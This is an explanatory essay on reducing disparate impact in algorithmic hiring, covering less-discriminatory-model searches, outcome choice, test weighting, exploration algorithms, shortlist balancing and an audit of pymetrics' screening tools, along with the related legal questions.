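Black and colleagues argue that when a model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory one "almost always exists", but that developers rarely find it unless they look. They cite a study of criminal risk assessment in which Coston and colleagues reduced a racial gap in selection rates by more than 10% while keeping accuracy within 1%. They also cite FairPlay, a company that tests lending models for banks, which found no suitable alternative in 100 attempts but found some in 300. This suggests that the limit is often money and computing time.

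Their main case is Upstart, an online lender whose model used data on borrowers' education. After civil rights groups objected, Upstart let an independent monitor test the model. The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones, so it looked for alternatives by trying every combination of the model's inputs and experimenting with the settings. It counted an alternative as performing equally well if its performance fell within the range that chance could produce for the original model. One alternative that fell within a narrow version of that range (68% confidence) significantly reduced the gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants, and another that fell within a wide version (95%) reduced them further.

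Upstart refused to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would make the model unacceptably less accurate. By then the search had taken almost two years, and Upstart had already replaced the model. Two of the article's authors advised the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a party to the monitoring agreement, so they are not neutral observers. The case shows that alternatives can exist in a working business, but also that the two sides can agree on the numbers and still disagree about what "equally good" means. Oddly, under the monitor's test, a company with little data would have to accept a larger loss of accuracy than a company with plenty, because its model is more uncertain.

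Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out when accuracy itself rules out equal selection rates. They define a model's usefulness, *U*, as the share of good applicants it selects minus *λ* times the share of poor applicants it selects, where *λ* expresses how much the employer minds a bad choice. If good applicants are more common in group A, some rule with equal selection rates can match any model whose *U* is no higher than

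*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*A ÷ *n*good, *λ* × *n*B ÷ *n*poor) × (*b*A − *b*B)

Here *n* is the number of people in each category and *b* is the proportion of good applicants in each group. In the example, with *λ* = 1, the limit is 1 − 0.83 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.83. Models 1 and 2 both have a *U* of 60/80 − 20/120 = 0.58, so their accuracy does not require either model to select the groups at different rates.

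This is a useful answer to an employer who says that any reduction in disparity must reduce accuracy. But as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the employer can build the better model, because reaching the limit requires knowing in advance who will do well. They also prove that finding the *least* discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But an employer with full information could efficiently find a model very close to it, so the proof is a weak reason not to look for a less discriminatory model.

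### Whether the gains hold on new applicants

Chance partly explains why one model out of a hundred has the smallest gap, so its gap will usually be larger among new applicants. To measure how much of the improvement remains, Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 versions of each kind of model, drew up to 100 at a time, chose the version with the smallest gap on one set of records and tested it on another.

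The gains also appeared on a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, retraining on random samples of the records reduced the gap in selection rates by about one percentage point compared with the average candidate model, and *U* rose slightly. The gap fell by 4.5 points with single decision trees and by 1.7 points with logistic regression, but the logistic regression models became less useful. On a smaller set of German credit records, which had little initial disparity, the search made no significant difference.

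Neither dataset concerned hiring, and most of these gains are small. Narrowing Model 1's gap by one point would raise its impact ratio only from 0.60 to about 0.62. An employer that needs a ratio of 0.80 will probably have to change the inputs or the outcome, not just retrain the same kind of model with different random choices.

Even a careful search often misses the least discriminatory model. With resampled random forests on the income data, the chosen model had the smallest gap on new records only 37% of the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore oppose punishing a company merely because it considered and rejected a model that later proved less discriminatory.

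A rejected applicant who proposes an alternative in court faces the reverse problem. By then the records show how the tool treated its applicants, and an expert could write a rule that fits those records perfectly but fails on everyone else. Laufer and colleagues want courts to judge a proposed model by how it could reasonably be expected to perform, given what the employer knew before launch. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a formal statistical test, which starts by assuming that no better model exists. A better model must be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and must improve on at least one of these measures. The starting assumption favours employers with few records, because a small sample will seldom disprove it.

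Black and colleagues would require employers to search reasonably for a less discriminatory alternative before using a model with a disparate impact, and to prove in court that they had done so. No court had considered such a duty when they wrote. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that regulators have at times encouraged these searches, but the federal agencies have since turned against disparate-impact enforcement. An employer that searches before launch does not violate the score-adjustment ban, though a plaintiff could still argue that it chose a neutral tool in order to change the racial balance. If an employer finds a good alternative and doesn't use it, plaintiffs could use the search results as evidence against it.

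### Changing what the model predicts

Searching among models does little good if they all predict the wrong thing. In the club example, every accurate model of past hiring would favour club members. Predicting performance instead removes the recruiters' bias from the outcome the model is trained to predict, if the company measures performance fairly.

Black and colleagues describe how much the choice of outcome can matter in tax enforcement. Researchers changed a model for selecting audits so that it predicted how much income people had failed to report instead of whether they had under-reported. This shifted the recommended audits from lower-income and Black taxpayers towards a richer and whiter group, without the model having to use taxpayers' race.

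In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) compared two models using data on applicants for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. One model predicted whom the recruiters would interview. The other, trained only on interviewed applicants, predicted who would be hired. When the two models disagreed about interviewed candidates, the company had hired 17–20% of those the hiring model preferred and only 5–8% of those the recruiter model preferred. Imitating the recruiters, which Li and colleagues describe as a common approach, would have wasted many interviews.

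But the better outcome did not produce a more diverse group. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people the recruiters interviewed and only 4.2% of those the hiring model would have chosen. A more accurate model can widen a disparity if the groups differ in the new outcome, or if the company has seen too few people from one group to judge them well. The new outcome still depended on managers' opinions, since managers decide whom to hire.

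Job performance would be a better outcome to predict in principle, but the data are scarce. Of nearly 49,000 applicants in the company's training records, only 296 had performance ratings. Ratings also take months or years to collect and may reflect supervisors' bias. An employer may have to record a more objective measure, such as completed projects or resolved customer complaints, over several hiring rounds before it can train a useful model.

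Changing the outcome the model predicts carries little legal risk if the employer does it before anyone applies. The employer can explain the change without mentioning race or sex, on the grounds that past hiring decisions were never a measure of ability. It needs group data only to check the result.

### Tests that predict well and tests with small gaps

Personnel psychologists have for decades studied a similar choice, which they call the diversity–validity dilemma. Some tests that predict job performance well also produce large score gaps between groups. The standard example is the general mental ability test, on which Black applicants in the United States score well below white applicants on average. An employer that drops the test may hire less capable people, but one that relies on it heavily will select few Black applicants.

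The dilemma looks less severe than it once did. For years, psychologists cited a correlation of 0.51 between mental ability tests and job performance, which placed these tests among the best predictors available. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31, arguing that earlier researchers had over-corrected their figures. Their estimate was 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions. The average gap between Black and white applicants is about 0.79 standard deviations on ability tests and 0.23 in structured interviews.

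The table applies these estimates to an employer that sets its cutoff so that 30% of white applicants pass. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the correlation between the test and the interview is 0.2.

| Method | Correlation with performance | Gap in standard deviations | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability test alone | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Test and interview, equal weight | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
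| Interview with three times the test's weight | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Interview alone | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Adding an interview to the test greatly improves prediction but reduces the gap only to 0.66, which is above the midpoint of the two measures' separate gaps, 0.51. This is because averaging two imperfect measures cancels some of the noise in each, so the group difference is larger relative to the remaining variation. Giving the interview more weight then raises the impact ratio from 0.40 to 0.56 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropping the test altogether raises the ratio to 0.75 but makes predictions less accurate.

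The trade-off is real, but an employer may be able to reduce the disparity somewhat before facing it. Even with the interview alone, the ratio stays below 0.80, so an employer that chooses its tests sensibly may still have a disparity to defend. Interviews are also expensive, and an employer with 2,000 applicants wants an algorithm because it cannot interview them all. It could still have the algorithm give less weight to, say, SAT scores and more to samples of actual work.

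If the employer sets the weights in advance and uses the same ones for everyone, they do not adjust anyone's score by race. In *Ricci*, New Haven argued that it could have given the written exam less weight, but the candidates had already taken the exam, and the Supreme Court warned that changing the formula at that point could have violated the score-adjustment ban.

### Learning about unfamiliar applicants

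A model trained on past hires has little data on the kinds of people the company seldom interviewed. If it gives them low scores, the company won't interview them and won't collect the data that could show the scores were wrong. Li and colleagues compare this problem to a gambler's choice among slot machines. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may miss a barely tried one that pays more.

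Their solution is an algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is √((*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ*V*⁻¹(*x* − *x̄*)), where *x* stands for the applicant's characteristics, *x̄* for the average applicant's and *V* for how much the characteristics vary in the training records. It is largest for people with characteristics that are rare in those records. Suppose a typical applicant has a predicted chance of 12% with an uncertainty of 1 point, and an unusual one has a predicted chance of 9% with an uncertainty of 4 points. If the bonus is about twice the uncertainty, their scores are about 14 and 17, so the unusual applicant gets the interview. The predicted chance for similar applicants then rises if they do well and falls if they do badly, and the bonus shrinks either way as the records accumulate.

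Salem and colleagues also account for uncertainty by giving each applicant a score range, but their method picks at random between applicants whose ranges overlap. The exploring algorithm instead ranks applicants by the top of their range.

The company's data covered 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and even then only one interview in ten led to a hire. Li and colleagues trained a standard model and an exploring model on the applications from 2016 and 2017. They let each model choose interviewees from the later applicants, updating it after every hundred applicants.

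| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Estimated share of those selected who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. Compared with the recruiters, the exploring model would have interviewed more than twice as many of them and nearly tripled the rate at which interviews led to a hire. Because it explores, it would have led to five fewer hires per hundred interviews than the standard model, though better information should make up for some of that loss later.

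The hire rates are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants who were not interviewed would have done. Li and colleagues based the estimates on the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. This would mislead if recruiters could spot weak candidates in ways the data do not record. To check, the researchers relied on the company's random assignment of résumés to screeners. Applicants chosen by strict screeners were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners had no such ability. Among applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient screener, those with high exploring scores were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

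This evidence is good for a simulation on past data, but the study did not test the method on live applicants. The exploring model could learn only from people the recruiters had also interviewed. "Hired" means that the company made an offer and the person accepted, so it doesn't measure how well the person did the job.

The main result also depends on group data. The exploring model received each applicant's race, ethnicity and sex, so belonging to a rare group could directly raise an applicant's bonus. Two people with otherwise identical files could get different scores because of race, which is hard to describe as anything but disparate treatment. When Li and colleagues withheld those characteristics, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and the estimated hire rate fell only slightly.

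Either version could face a disparate-impact claim. Asian applicants were 58% of the pool but 43% of those the group-aware version chose, and their selection rate was less than half that of Black applicants. In the blind version, white applicants were 30% of the pool and 23% of those chosen, and their selection rate was about 70% of the Asian rate. An employer would have to justify those disparities too. It could point to the high hire rates, but it would need evidence from its own applicants.

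The blind version is nevertheless the most promising remedy for a company that has seen few applicants of a particular kind. It rewards any rare background, including an unusual degree or career. It also corrects itself, so if the unfamiliar applicants turn out to be weaker, the gain in diversity will disappear, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

### Recruiting more widely

An employer can keep the same model and change who applies, for example by advertising at more colleges. This has the least legal risk, because nobody loses an interview through a change in scoring. The employer pays for advertising and for handling more applications, but this need not reduce accuracy.

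However, recruitment cannot repair a biased tool. Suppose a tool passes 30 of 100 applicants from group A and 18 of 100 from group B. The employer then doubles the number of applicants from B to 200, with the same mix of qualifications, and keeps the same cutoff. The tool now passes 36 applicants from B, whose share of those who pass rises from 37.5% to 54.5%. But the impact ratio is still 0.60, because the tool still passes 18% of applicants from B and 30% from A. If the new applicants are less qualified on average, the ratio will fall. Wider recruitment helps balance a workforce, but a disparate-impact claim concerns selection rates.

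Employers can also try to diversify the shortlist instead of the pool. In 2019, LinkedIn engineers described a system that reorders recruiters' search results so that the proportion of women near the top matches the proportion among all candidates who fit the search. In a large experiment, nearly three times as many searches produced representative results. LinkedIn found no significant change in its business measures and then introduced the system for all users of its recruiting product. The experiment is good evidence that recruiters will tolerate a more representative list, but it did not measure who got the jobs.

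Prasanna Parasurama and Panos Ipeirotis studied that next step with nearly 800,000 applications to technology companies. They found that a gender-balanced shortlist does not necessarily lead employers to hire many more women, even if the hiring manager is unbiased. The result depends on how closely the manager's criteria match the algorithm's. Suppose an algorithm shortlists eight men and two women, and the employer replaces the three lowest-ranked men with the next three women. If the manager values the same things as the algorithm, the manager will also rank the added women near the bottom, and few will get an offer. They have a much better chance if the manager looks for other qualities.

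Parasurama and Ipeirotis therefore suggest an algorithm that complements the manager's judgment instead of copying it. In their simulations, this increased the number of women hired without much loss of quality. The finding is a problem for companies that train screening tools to imitate their managers, because such tools make a balanced shortlist nearly useless.

A balanced shortlist also differs legally from a wider advertisement. If an employer drops a man from the shortlist to make room for a woman, it has used sex to decide between them. LinkedIn's reordering raises a similar question, because it uses gender to decide which candidates recruiters see first.

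### What one vendor's tools did in practice

The best evidence on whether such remedies work in ordinary use comes from pymetrics, a company that sold screening tools to large employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics could not veto the findings.

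Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and planning ability. The games contained no names, schools or hobbies. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the job from that of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, on average 58% of them. It scored applicants on how closely they resembled current employees, so it could carry forward any bias that shaped that workforce.

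Pymetrics also tried to remove bias from each model before using it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues give few details of the method and could not see which alternative models pymetrics had considered.

In the pooled data, the precautions appear to have worked. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 0.90 times the highest. Pymetrics had reported similar results from its own analysis.

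Pooling jobs can hide disparities that run in opposite directions. Suppose one job selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and another selects 40% of A and 60% of B. With equal numbers of applicants, the pooled rates are both 50%, yet each job has an impact ratio of 0.67. The Uniform Guidelines call for employers to examine each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues did the same.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
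|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the highest rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These positions had both an impact ratio below 0.8 and a gap too large to be chance, after a correction for the number of positions tested. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6%. Only four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

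The study does not show that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not tell whether the models were valid or whether a better one existed. Many applicants were outside the United States, and about 60% had no recorded race. Still, a constraint during training did not guarantee a small gap among the people who later applied. One plausible reason is that the applicants for a particular job differed from the people on whom pymetrics had tested the model. An employer should therefore repeat the test with its own applicants, job by job, rather than rely on a vendor's overall figures. New York City's guidance on bias audits does not help with this, because its worked example appears to pool positions and even employers.

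### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also asked how often the same person failed with every employer they applied to. Pymetrics kept applicants' game results for 330 days and reused them for new applications, so one set of unusual results could affect a person's applications to several employers. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have received none. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected every time. That is only about 21 people, but the rate of total rejection was higher than chance for every number of applications. The researchers found no such excess in the Kline experiment's data, where the employers' decisions looked independent.

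They then ran 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But applicants would have needed to apply for about 25 related positions to have less than a 0.1% risk of being rejected from all of them, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Repeated rejection may be justified if the person is unsuited to these jobs, but the study could not test whether this was so. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning shared algorithms by a quick analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop. The concern is more serious when a tool is inaccurate, because an applicant it underrates has fewer second chances. Searching for better models might not help, because models that rely on the same games may keep underrating the same people. Exploration could help, but only if some employer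 takes a chance on the applicant and the others learn from the result.

### Losing the data

All these remedies depend on someone comparing results by group, which is becoming harder. In July 2026, the EEOC proposed abolishing the annual workforce reports, which cover companies with at least 100 employees. Before the proposal, Bommasani and colleagues listed these reports among the few sources agencies had for monitoring hiring, and wanted the agencies to collect more.

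The reports count employees, not applicants, so they could not have revealed the disparities at pymetrics' clients. They are more useful for judging recruitment, because they show whether a company employs unusually few women or Black workers in a type of job. Without them, the agency and researchers would find it harder to identify companies worth investigating.

If the reports were abolished, employers could still collect data on their own applicants. Without that data, an employer could not tell Model 1 from Model 2, and a rejected applicant who obtained the data elsewhere could still sue over the model the employer chose. Some employers may be tempted to stop collecting it anyway, because records of a disparity can help a plaintiff.
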